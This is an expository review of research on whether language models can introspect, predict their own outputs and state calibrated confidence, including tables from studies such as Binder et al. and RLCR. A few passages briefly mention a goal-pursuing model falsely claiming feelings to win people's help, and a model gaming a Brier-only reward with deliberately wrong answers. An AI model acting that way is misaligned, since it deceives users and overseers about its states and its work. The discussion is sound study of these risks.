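Most people who use a commercial chatbot can't see its token probabilities, but they can ask it how sure it is. A useful reply could either report the probability the model gave its answer or estimate the chance that the answer is right. Suppose a chat model gives each of 100 answers a token probability of 0.99, and 80 are right. A faithful report would be 99%, while a calibrated estimate would be 80%.

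### Checking reports against the probabilities

Researchers can compute the probability an open-weight model assigns to any sentence and check the model's own reports against it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) uses this method to test 21 such models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without training them for the task.

Their first experiment used minimal pairs, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". The model's direct preference is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two sentences. To get its reported preference, the researchers labelled the sentences 1 and 2, asked, for example, which was better English, and compared the log-probabilities of "1" and "2" as the reply. They asked in both orders and averaged the results, since a model may favour one label. Suppose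 the log-probability of "1" is 2.5 higher than that of "2" when the grammatical sentence comes first, and 0.5 higher when it comes second. The second result counts against the grammatical sentence, so the reported preference for it is (2.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 1.0.

In the second experiment, models had to say which of two words better continued a passage, for example whether cosmetics use olive oil as their "base" or "untrained". It used 1,000 passages each of Wikipedia text, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. A random string has no right continuation, so knowing English helps little in guessing which word a particular model prefers.

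Both methods usually gave the right sentence or word, which suggests that the models could process the questions. But they often gave different answers on individual grammar pairs. Their agreement was about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Even if a model's reports closely matched its probabilities, this wouldn't show that it has privileged self-access, meaning knowledge of its own states that an outside observer with the same text lacks. Two models that learned from similar text will have similar probabilities, so either model's reports will partly predict the other's probabilities too. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's reports match its own probabilities better than a near-identical model's. The OLMo 2 family allows this comparison because its developers trained several versions on the same data in different orders. The table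 shows the average correlation between the preferences models report and those measured directly from their probabilities, across the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo models.

| Test | With another OLMo model's probabilities | With the model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, pairs on which models disagreed | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | 0.363 |
| Last word, Wikipedia | 0.354 | 0.361 |
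| Last word, news | 0.395 | 0.398 |
| Last word, nonsense | 0.155 | 0.161 |
| Last word, random strings | 0.180 | 0.188 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Across all 21 models, a model's reports matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but a model had no further advantage in predicting itself. The same was true among the models with at least 70 billion parameters.

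The strictest comparison covers only base models, in two sizes, that had not been trained to answer questions. Also, five of the eight grammar questions were about English, and only three were about what the model itself would produce. A model can answer the five correctly from its knowledge of grammar without reporting anything about itself, so averaging over all eight could hide a small advantage on the other three. The word-prediction results are harder to explain this way. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better, though most don't provide the necessary scores.

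### Can a model tell its own temperature?

Whether a report counts as introspection depends partly on the definition. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a lightweight definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report.

One of their examples fails this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a poem about elephants and then described a creative process that included reading the poem aloud several times. The model can't do that, so it was most likely imitating how people describe writing.

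Their other example is the sampling temperature. Gemini 1.0 Pro usually answered that it had none when simply asked to estimate it, and sometimes confused it with body temperature. Comșa and Shanahan then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote of hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". They count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence's style, and the style led the model to its answer. They present it as an illustration of the concept and did not measure how often such answers are right.

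Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a report can be correct, and partly caused by the state it describes, without being introspection. If an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and later shows them the reading, the person can correctly report a fever that helped cause the report. This isn't introspection, because anyone could have read the thermometer. They propose a stricter definition, on which introspection must give more reliable information about a system's internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less.

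They also tested the elephant prompt on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini Flash models, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Whatever the real temperature, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence. Three of the four models also reported a high temperature more often after writing about imaginary creatures.

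The researchers then showed all four models sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5, along with the original request. A model judging a sentence it had just written was no more accurate than a different model judging the same kind of sentence, and neither did better than chance.

Chance-level accuracy is a problem for the light definition too, since it requires accurate reports. It also makes the comparison between models less informative. If a single short sentence reveals almost nothing about the temperature, even a model with some self-access could do no better than an outsider. Temperature is also an unusual thing to ask a model about, because sampling happens outside the network, so the network can infer the temperature only from the tokens that come back. A model could in principle have an advantage over an outsider, because it has computed how probable each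 of those tokens was, and a run of improbable ones suggests a high temperature. The experiment showed no sign that models use this information.

### Predicting their own replies

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Me, Myself, and π* that models without special training, including commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, did better on average at tasks about their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021). Some tasks required the models to answer without reasoning in writing. They had to name, for example, the fourth word of the reply they would give to a prompt, or predict which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. In other tasks, they identified which of five versions of a question had produced a reply, or wrote clues from which a fresh copy of the same model had to guess a secret word. Accuracy at naming the right word of a reply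 ranged from 38% to 60%.

The other models in this comparison came from different developers or were different versions, not near-identical copies. Two copies of one model share the same associations, so one can guess the other's secret word without either having access to its own states. The results therefore don't contradict the OLMo comparison, which was designed to remove the advantage of shared associations.

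GPT-5.2 also predicted what it would choose in the ethical dilemmas if it reasoned first. These predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were, which could mean that it can partly anticipate where its reasoning will lead. But closeness was measured by KL divergence, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, so a model that merely became less sure when asked for a prediction would also score better.

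*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do, and attributes this to each model's access to the concepts it has learned. It doesn't treat such results as evidence that a model is aware of its own processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for some apparent successes. In the tests it examined, a linear probe given only the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the model itself. In October 2026, the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* still called the evidence for privileged access mixed. That evidence includes a positive result from Binder and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour.

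### Stated confidence and accuracy

A model can usefully estimate whether it is right without access to its probabilities. For example, it could learn from text that obscure questions are hard and state lower confidence on them.

In 2023, asking chat models to state their confidence looked like a way to correct their overconfidence. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five chat models for an answer and the probability that it was right. Most of the models returned no token probabilities, so they compared the stated probabilities with semantic confidence, the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. In another version, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and they used the guess with the highest probability. The table shows some of the expected calibration errors.

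| Model and test | Share of ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 2, SciQ | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B, SciQ | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

On the science questions in SciQ, most of the improvement came from asking for four guesses. Tian and colleagues compare this with a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. It may also happen simply because a model that divides its confidence among four guesses has less left for the first. Asking for four guesses brought GPT-4's stated confidence on SciQ closer to its actual accuracy, but didn't make that confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a measure of how accurate a model is when it answers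 only the questions it is most confident about, GPT-4 scored 0.820 with sampling and 0.815 with four guesses. On TruthfulQA, this score rose from 0.462 to 0.619. Reasoning in writing before stating a confidence didn't improve calibration.

Stated confidence isn't always better calibrated. In 2026, Matta and colleagues tested a Qwen reasoning model and found that its stated confidence was much worse calibrated than how often it gave each answer across repeated samples.

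### Where the two kinds of confidence diverge

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks. Each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with the token probability of the chosen option, after rescaling the options' probabilities to add up to 1.

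Across individual questions, the average correlation between the two measures was only 0.135, so one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. Averages for each combination of model, task and prompt correlated at 0.48, but mainly because instruction-tuned models scored higher on both measures. Among instruction-tuned models alone, the averages were uncorrelated.

A low correlation wouldn't matter if the stated numbers were better estimates of accuracy, since a chat model with inflated token probabilities should state a lower number. But in this study, instruction-tuned models had an average calibration error of 0.287 for their stated confidence, compared with 0.191 for base models.

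Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel because information is lost when a model puts its internal confidence into words. If a model rates three answers 9 out of 10 when their probabilities are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.99, a reader can't recover the differences from the ratings. Models that used more of the scale better preserved the ranking of answers by probability, although their ratings could still be far from the probabilities.

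Adding criticism, praise or irrelevant remarks to the prompt raised the ratings and weakened their link to the probabilities. Telling a model to base its rating on its final-layer probabilities made no significant difference, as expected if the model can't access them.

Even coarse ratings can be useful. In a small test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times. A plain majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and a vote weighted by the model's ratings was right 78.3% of the time. The plain vote used a separate set of answers without ratings, so some of the gain might come from the change of prompt.

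### How a model computes the confidence it states

One way to find out what a stated confidence measures is to trace how the model produces it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, using trivia questions with short answers. They investigated whether the model works out its confidence when asked for it or earlier, just after finishing its answer.

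Their prompt contained the question and the model's answer, then a line break, then the request for a confidence rating, ending with a colon. The activations at the line break can't depend on the request, because it comes later. Three of their experiments show that these activations nevertheless affect the rating:

- Pushing the activations at the line break towards high or low confidence raised or lowered the rating. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. A similar push at the final colon worked best later, in layers 30 to 35, and a push at the token just after the line break did nothing.
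- The researchers replaced the activations at the line break with those from another question. When the other question was one on which the model had low confidence, a high rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same.
- With a shorter prompt, stopping the final colon from receiving information from the line break changed up to 21% of the ratings. Cutting it off from the question and answer instead changed only about 10%, no more than a control did.

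The model therefore seems to assess its answer right after finishing it, store the result, and retrieve it when someone asks. The effects were partial, and cutting the link from the line break to the colon made no difference with the longer prompt, so the information can also take other routes.

The stored assessment reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Changing activations at the token just before the answer, which produce the probabilities of the answer's first token, did not affect the rating.

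Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. This evaluation draws on information other than the token probabilities, but Gemma's stated confidence was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of its answer tokens. Some information may also get lost between the stored assessment and the stated confidence, as seems to happen in forecasting models, where probes can be better calibrated than stated confidence.

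These findings come from only three open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The pattern was similar in Qwen2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, which reasons before it answers, the line break also mattered, but information about confidence was spread across the reasoning too. Nobody has shown that large commercial models compute their stated confidence in the same way.

### Describing the whole range of answers

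A single percentage leaves out what else the model might have answered. A model that writes "Paris" in 75% of its runs could instead report that the answer is probably Paris but might be Toulouse or Marseille. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can summarize their own possible answers in this way.

Their measure starts from the idea that a perfect summary is as informative as a large sample of the model's answers. The researchers sample 50 answers to a question, then draw a new answer and remove one word. A second model, the judge, has to fill the gap twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. In their example, the missing word is the surname of Australia's first prime minister:

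| What the judge has read | "Barton" | "Deakin" | "Fisher" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| The 50 answers | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The score is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over many words, answers and questions, so lower is better. In 93% of cases, the measure gave a better score to a good summary than to one that left out some possibilities or details. Its scores also agreed with human ratings nearly as well as the raters agreed with each other.

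The researchers tested 20 open models on three question sets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They compared each model's plain answer with three summaries: one the model wrote directly, one it wrote after reasoning about the possibilities, and one of 20 of its own sampled answers. The table shows scores in thousandths.

| Model | Plain answer | Direct summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
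|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |

Without samples, the summaries were usually no better than the plain answer, and often worse. A few small models gained one or two thousandths. The plain answer is hard to beat because it is already the best summary when a model always gives the same answer, as Qwen2.5 72B did on half of the questions. Models trained to reason did no better.

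The summaries failed because they listed possibilities that the model would hardly ever produce. Qwen2.5 72B's summaries after reasoning offered alternatives about two-thirds of the time when its sampled answers all agreed, and about 85% of the time when they disagreed. Whether a summary sounded uncertain therefore revealed little about whether the model's answers varied.

Fine-tuning on 10,000 good summaries improved Qwen3 8B's scores on the training questions but not on new questions from the same set, so the model had probably memorised the summaries.

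Giving the model its own sampled answers to read did help. With them, Qwen2.5 72B summarised its distribution about as well as people who read samples of its answers, though this took about three times as long as a plain answer. Comșa and Shanahan similarly suggest that a model could sample several answers out of the user's sight and report how well they agree. Such a report would count as introspection on their definition but not on the stricter one, since an outsider could take the same samples and summarise them with no more computation.

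A summary can misdescribe the model's distribution and still help a user find the right answer. For Qwen2.5 72B, the correct answer appeared in 71.3% of the plain answers, 74.1% of the summaries after reasoning and 76.0% of the summaries of samples. However, text that names more candidates has more chances to include the right one.

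## Training models to know and report their own confidence

Without special training, models are poor at reporting their own probabilities and show little sign of knowing more about themselves than an outside observer could learn. Researchers have therefore tried to train this ability, some by checking a model's reports against its behaviour and others by rewarding it for stating a confidence that matches its accuracy.

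### From questions people can check to questions they can't

In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) look for a way to find out whether AI systems have experiences, desires or other states that might matter morally. They propose training a model to answer questions about itself that researchers can check, such as whether it knows the answer to a question, how it would respond to a prompt, or whether it wrote a given text. They hope the model will learn to consult its internal states, and will keep doing so when asked questions whose answers nobody can check, such as "Do you feel pain?" To test this, researchers would leave whole categories of checkable questions out of the training and see how well the model answers them.

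They consider current models' self-reports worthless as evidence. Pretraining text is full of people describing their feelings and of claims about what AI can and can't feel, so a model can write "I am in pain" just by predicting text. Human feedback adds other biases, since users of a romantic chatbot may reward it for claiming emotions, and a company that doubts AI consciousness may reward denials. Reports of confidence have the same problem. A model could report that it is bad at arithmetic only because many articles describe language models that way.

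One remedy is to remove text about feelings and consciousness from the training data, but this is expensive and may leave the model without the words it needs to report on itself. Perez and Long also suggest a control model, trained on similar questions that don't require self-knowledge. If 20% of the control's replies include a claim to have preferences, and 50% of the self-report model's replies do, the odds of such a claim are 0.25 for the control and 1 for the self-report model. The ratio of these odds, 4, measures the added effect of self-report training.

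Perez and Long aren't confident that their proposal will work, and they raise several objections to it. A system that pursues goals might claim to have feelings in order to get people's help. Training might also create the state it was meant to detect. If developers reward a model both for being truthful and for reporting a certain preference, it can satisfy both demands only by having the preference. If the model still denied having it, the denial would be informative, since the training could only have made the preference more likely. A model may also give contradictory reports when it plays different characters, and each report could be true in its own context.

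### Predicting its own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to answer checkable questions about what they would do in hypothetical situations. For example, a model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should answer "u" when asked for the second character of its response. Other questions were about whether the model would reply with an even number or choose the option that makes more money. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples from six sets of prompts and tested it on six other sets with the same kinds of question.

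Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own behaviour from 32.6% to 49.4%. This alone doesn't show self-knowledge, because the model might have learned patterns that another model could learn from the same examples. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
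|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so a difference in capability alone can't explain the gap. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points. This comparison is less strict than the one with near-identical OLMo models, which found no self-access in models without this training, because GPT-4o and Llama learned from different text. A near-identical copy of Llama might have predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself.

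Binder and colleagues also changed the behaviour of the trained GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples contained no questions about hypothetical behaviour, but GPT-4o's predictions still partly followed the change. On new prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time.

The predictions also reflected the probabilities of several possible answers. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should then predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time and "e" 30%. On a task like this, training reduced the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama, had a gap of 21.3 points. The training examples contained only the most likely answer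 to each prompt, so they gave no direct information about the other answers. This is some of the best evidence that a model can learn to report its own output distribution, though the effect was weaker for Llama on other kinds of question.

The ability was narrow. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama was 74.5% accurate about whether a hint or a follow-up question would change its answer, and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate about Llama. The training didn't consistently help on other tests of self-knowledge either, which is discouraging for Perez and Long's proposal.

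### Is simulating an answer introspection?

Readers of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, the forum post that presented this work, offered a simpler explanation. When asked "If someone asked you for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, what would be the third letter of your response?", a model could learn to ignore the hypothetical, work out which country comes next, and give the third letter of its name. This would be a two-step calculation about countries, like working out the mother of the 42nd US president. A second model would fail to predict the first model's answer only because it would choose a different country.

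Binder and colleagues agree that models may simulate their answers in this way. Simulation would explain why models fail on reviews and stories, which are too long to work out internally before writing the first word. The researchers still call it introspection, since a model that simulates its choice and finds that it would take the more profitable option has learned something about itself. They also argue that the hypothetical question can't be just a rewording of the original, because models do badly on it before training. The sceptics reply that training may teach models to treat it as a rewording.

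Another experiment by Naphade and colleagues fits the sceptical account. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to 500 prompts with arbitrary words, and the training included no questions about the model itself. Afterwards the model was better at naming those words when asked what its first or second word would be. Learning to give an answer had apparently also taught it to give the same answer when asked what it would say. The researchers limited its replies to the 50 words used in training, which made the task easier.

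The dispute matters less for reports of confidence than for reports of feelings. To report how likely it is to say "Canberra", a model needs only to simulate its possible answers and describe how the probability is spread over them. Simulation would not show why one answer is more likely than the others, or whether that answer is true.

### Reporting what drives a decision

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested models' reports about the reasons for their choices. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 decisions by 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between two flats. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 for five features, such as ceiling height, and chose the option with the higher weighted total. The training data included the choices but not the weights.

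The researchers used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned, then asked it in a separate conversation how heavily it weighed each feature. Next, they trained the models on examples of correct reports and tested them on other characters, including new ones for whom they had taught the models no weights. The table shows the correlation between reported and actual weights.

| Model and characters | Before training in reporting | After |
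|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, taught weights | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini, taught weights | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, its own assumptions | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini, its own assumptions | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The models couldn't have guessed the random weights from common sense, and the original GPT-4o's reports correlated with them at only 0.10. The last two rows come closest to what Perez and Long hoped for, because the training improved reports about weights that nobody had trained into the model. But all the questions were about weights in a choice between two options. When a model reports what Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal, common sense can help with both the choice and the report. Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether the models were introspecting, and they note that learning a preference may also make a model tend to describe it correctly.

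### Explanations that keep up with the model

A set of correct self-reports can go out of date, because training a model on them also changes its behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this does less harm than one would expect. They added hints such as "Hint: A" to MMLU questions and recorded how Qwen3-8B answered with and without them. They then trained the model to say whether its answer would change if the hint were removed. The training minimised

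explanation loss + λ · (change in behaviour)

where the second term is the KL divergence between the original model's answers and the new ones. With λ at 1, the model's behaviour still drifted somewhat, so some of the explanations it had learned from no longer described it. On new questions where the original and the current behaviour called for different explanations, it gave the one that fitted its current behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements that depended on who told the story, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the penalty on changes in behaviour, the effect reversed, and the explanations fitted the original model better.

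The researchers also copied activations from one prompt into another and measured the effects on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the model had learned to explain its answer using much of the same computation that produced it.

The labels needn't be perfect. When Guo and colleagues replaced a random share of them with wrong ones, coupling appeared if at least 70% were right for the current model, and collapsed at 60%. But coupling also appeared when all the labels came from Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of the questions, so 70% can't be a general threshold. Llama's systematic differences seem to do less damage than random errors, although using its labels reduced the accuracy of Qwen's explanations from 88% to 69%.

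In another test, the model learned answers to nonsense questions while learning to explain its answers to ordinary ones. It then correctly explained its answers to the nonsense questions 90.5% of the time, though it hadn't been trained to explain them. A developer could use such reports to notice side effects of later training. But each model learned about only one kind of cue, and nobody has yet shown that reports of confidence also stay accurate as a model changes.

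### Ten models that learned to predict their own accuracy

A model needs more than knowledge of its own behaviour to predict whether it will be right, because the truth of an answer isn't a fact about the model. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what a model learns when it is trained to make this prediction. They used ten small open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, and multiple-choice questions on medicine, arithmetic and various academic subjects.

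One study defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the right option. Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage, which had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04 on average). They then added a LoRA adapter and a probe, and trained both to predict the original model's accuracy from the question and its options, before any answer. On questions from topics left out of training, the average correlation was 0.73, and the improvement held for every model and every set of questions. Part of the improvement may come from using a probe instead of a written percentage.

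Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with another property, output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's answers are:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the probabilities of the M options. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if one of them has all the probability. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on which option is right. The table shows the correlations for Qwen3.5-9B, tested on new topics within the subject it was trained on.

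| Subject | Predicted confidence and accuracy | Predicted confidence and consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The model had learned to predict its accuracy in arithmetic, but in medicine it had mostly learned to predict how concentrated its answers would be. Yax and colleagues attribute this to how much the test questions differed from the training questions. The arithmetic test was multiplication by a single digit, and the training had included harder multiplication as well as easy addition and subtraction. The medical test covered eyes, skin and physiology, which the training had left out.

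Two further results support this explanation. First, models trained on arithmetic predicted consistency better than accuracy when tested on medicine or academic subjects, and models trained on those subjects did the same when tested on arithmetic, so accuracy isn't inherently easier to predict on arithmetic questions. Second, across more than 38,000 test questions, predictions matched accuracy less closely and consistency more closely as the questions became less similar to the training data.

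On medicine and academic subjects, the models first learned to predict consistency, on both training and test questions. Later they learned their accuracy on individual training questions, but this didn't carry over to the test topics.

Yax and colleagues compare predicting accuracy to third-person knowledge, because a model learns how well it does on certain topics from records of its performance, as an outside observer could. Predicting consistency is more like first-person knowledge, because the model reads off a property of its own state, which it can do for any question. When they moved the probe from the end of the network to the middle, it still predicted consistency but largely stopped predicting accuracy. This suggests that the consistency predictions did not simply come from the option probabilities, which the model computes at the end of the network.

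This partly suits Perez and Long's purposes, because what carries over to new subjects is information about the model itself, but that is the less useful part for someone who wants to know whether an answer is true. This transfer may also explain why Kadavath and colleagues' model could rank arithmetic problems well after training only on trivia, although nobody has tested this.

### A consistent error

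Suppose that a model answers three questions with four options each, and option A is always right. The probabilities are invented.

| Question | A (right) | B | C | D | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Confidence based on consistency correctly separates question 1 from question 3, but it can't separate question 1 from question 2, where the model has firmly learned something false. The model would choose B in about 97 of 100 runs of question 2, so neither asking again nor measuring semantic confidence would reveal the error.

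Training doesn't necessarily correct this, even though it penalises every wrong prediction. Suppose questions like the first are nine times as common as questions like the second on an unfamiliar subject, and the model can't distinguish them. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.87, for both kinds. This prediction is well calibrated on average but far too high for every question of the second kind.

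Yax and colleagues found this pattern in the medical questions. Predicted confidence was high where accuracy was high, lower in the middle, and often high again where accuracy was close to zero. Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower on many questions. The study covers only small models that answer without reasoning, and a model that reasons might sometimes notice such a mistake. But if a model can't, its trained self-report on unfamiliar subjects adds little to what a researcher could compute from the option probabilities, though it would still be useful to someone who can't see them.

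### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning offers another way to train stated confidence. Rewards for confidence alone can make a model surer of its mistakes, so this method needs an answer key. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), in which the model reasons, answers, considers how uncertain it is, and writes a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

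R = y − (q − y)²

The second term is the Brier score. At a stated confidence of 0.9, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one, compared with 0.75 and −0.25 at a confidence of 0.5.

With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The first term removes this incentive. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 70% chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of 0.49, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong one, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

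Some proper scoring rules would encourage deliberately wrong answers. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would have a reward of 0. Damani and colleagues show that a bounded scoring rule avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

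They trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training, which rewards only correctness. The last three columns are averages over six other tests, on subjects from trivia to mathematics.

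| Source of confidence | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tests | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary training, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary training, token probability of answer | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary training, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
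| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's ECE was just 0.09 even when it was told to skip the analysis. The result was less clear after training on mathematics, where RLCR had the same ECE as a separate classifier on mathematics tests (0.10) but a lower AUROC (0.67 against 0.78).

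The token probabilities in the third row were far too high because the reasoning had usually already determined the answer. On HotpotQA, however, they ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. RLCR rewards only accuracy and calibration, so it doesn't train a model to report those probabilities. Success at this task therefore shows that a model can estimate its accuracy, but doesn't show that it can describe its own output distribution.

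On the other tests, an ECE of 0.21 is still high, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in several contradictory answers. Consistent errors on unfamiliar subjects could be part of the reason, but the findings may not transfer, because Damani and colleagues' models, unlike those of Yax and colleagues, reason before they answer.

### Thresholds, warnings and stubborn numbers

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) connects the RLCR reward to the decision whether to answer. Suppose a system answers only if its stated confidence q is at least a threshold t, and it scores 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the score is qy − q²/2, where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is half the RLCR reward. Dividing the score at any one threshold by 1 − t gives the rule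 that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, so RLCR in effect trains a model for the tests at every threshold at once.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same reward in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* and reduced a model's ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors that they classed as strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Before training, the activations that produced the confidence led to a high number whether the answer was right or wrong. Training mostly made these activations differ between right and wrong answers, and changed the rest of the model's processing little.

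A confidence score at the end can't show which step of the reasoning was doubtful, so the same researchers also trained a model to write a warning marker as soon as it became unsure. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and scored 0 with it. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it, so using the marker is better whenever p is below about 0.57. After training, 58.7% of wrong answers came with a warning, up from 38.0%. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines the two ideas by using confidence the model states both during its reasoning and at the end.

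Rewards of this kind don't always change the confidence a model reports. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on trivia for 437 steps with an RLCR-style reward. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers did little to tune the settings, so a better-tuned run might have succeeded.

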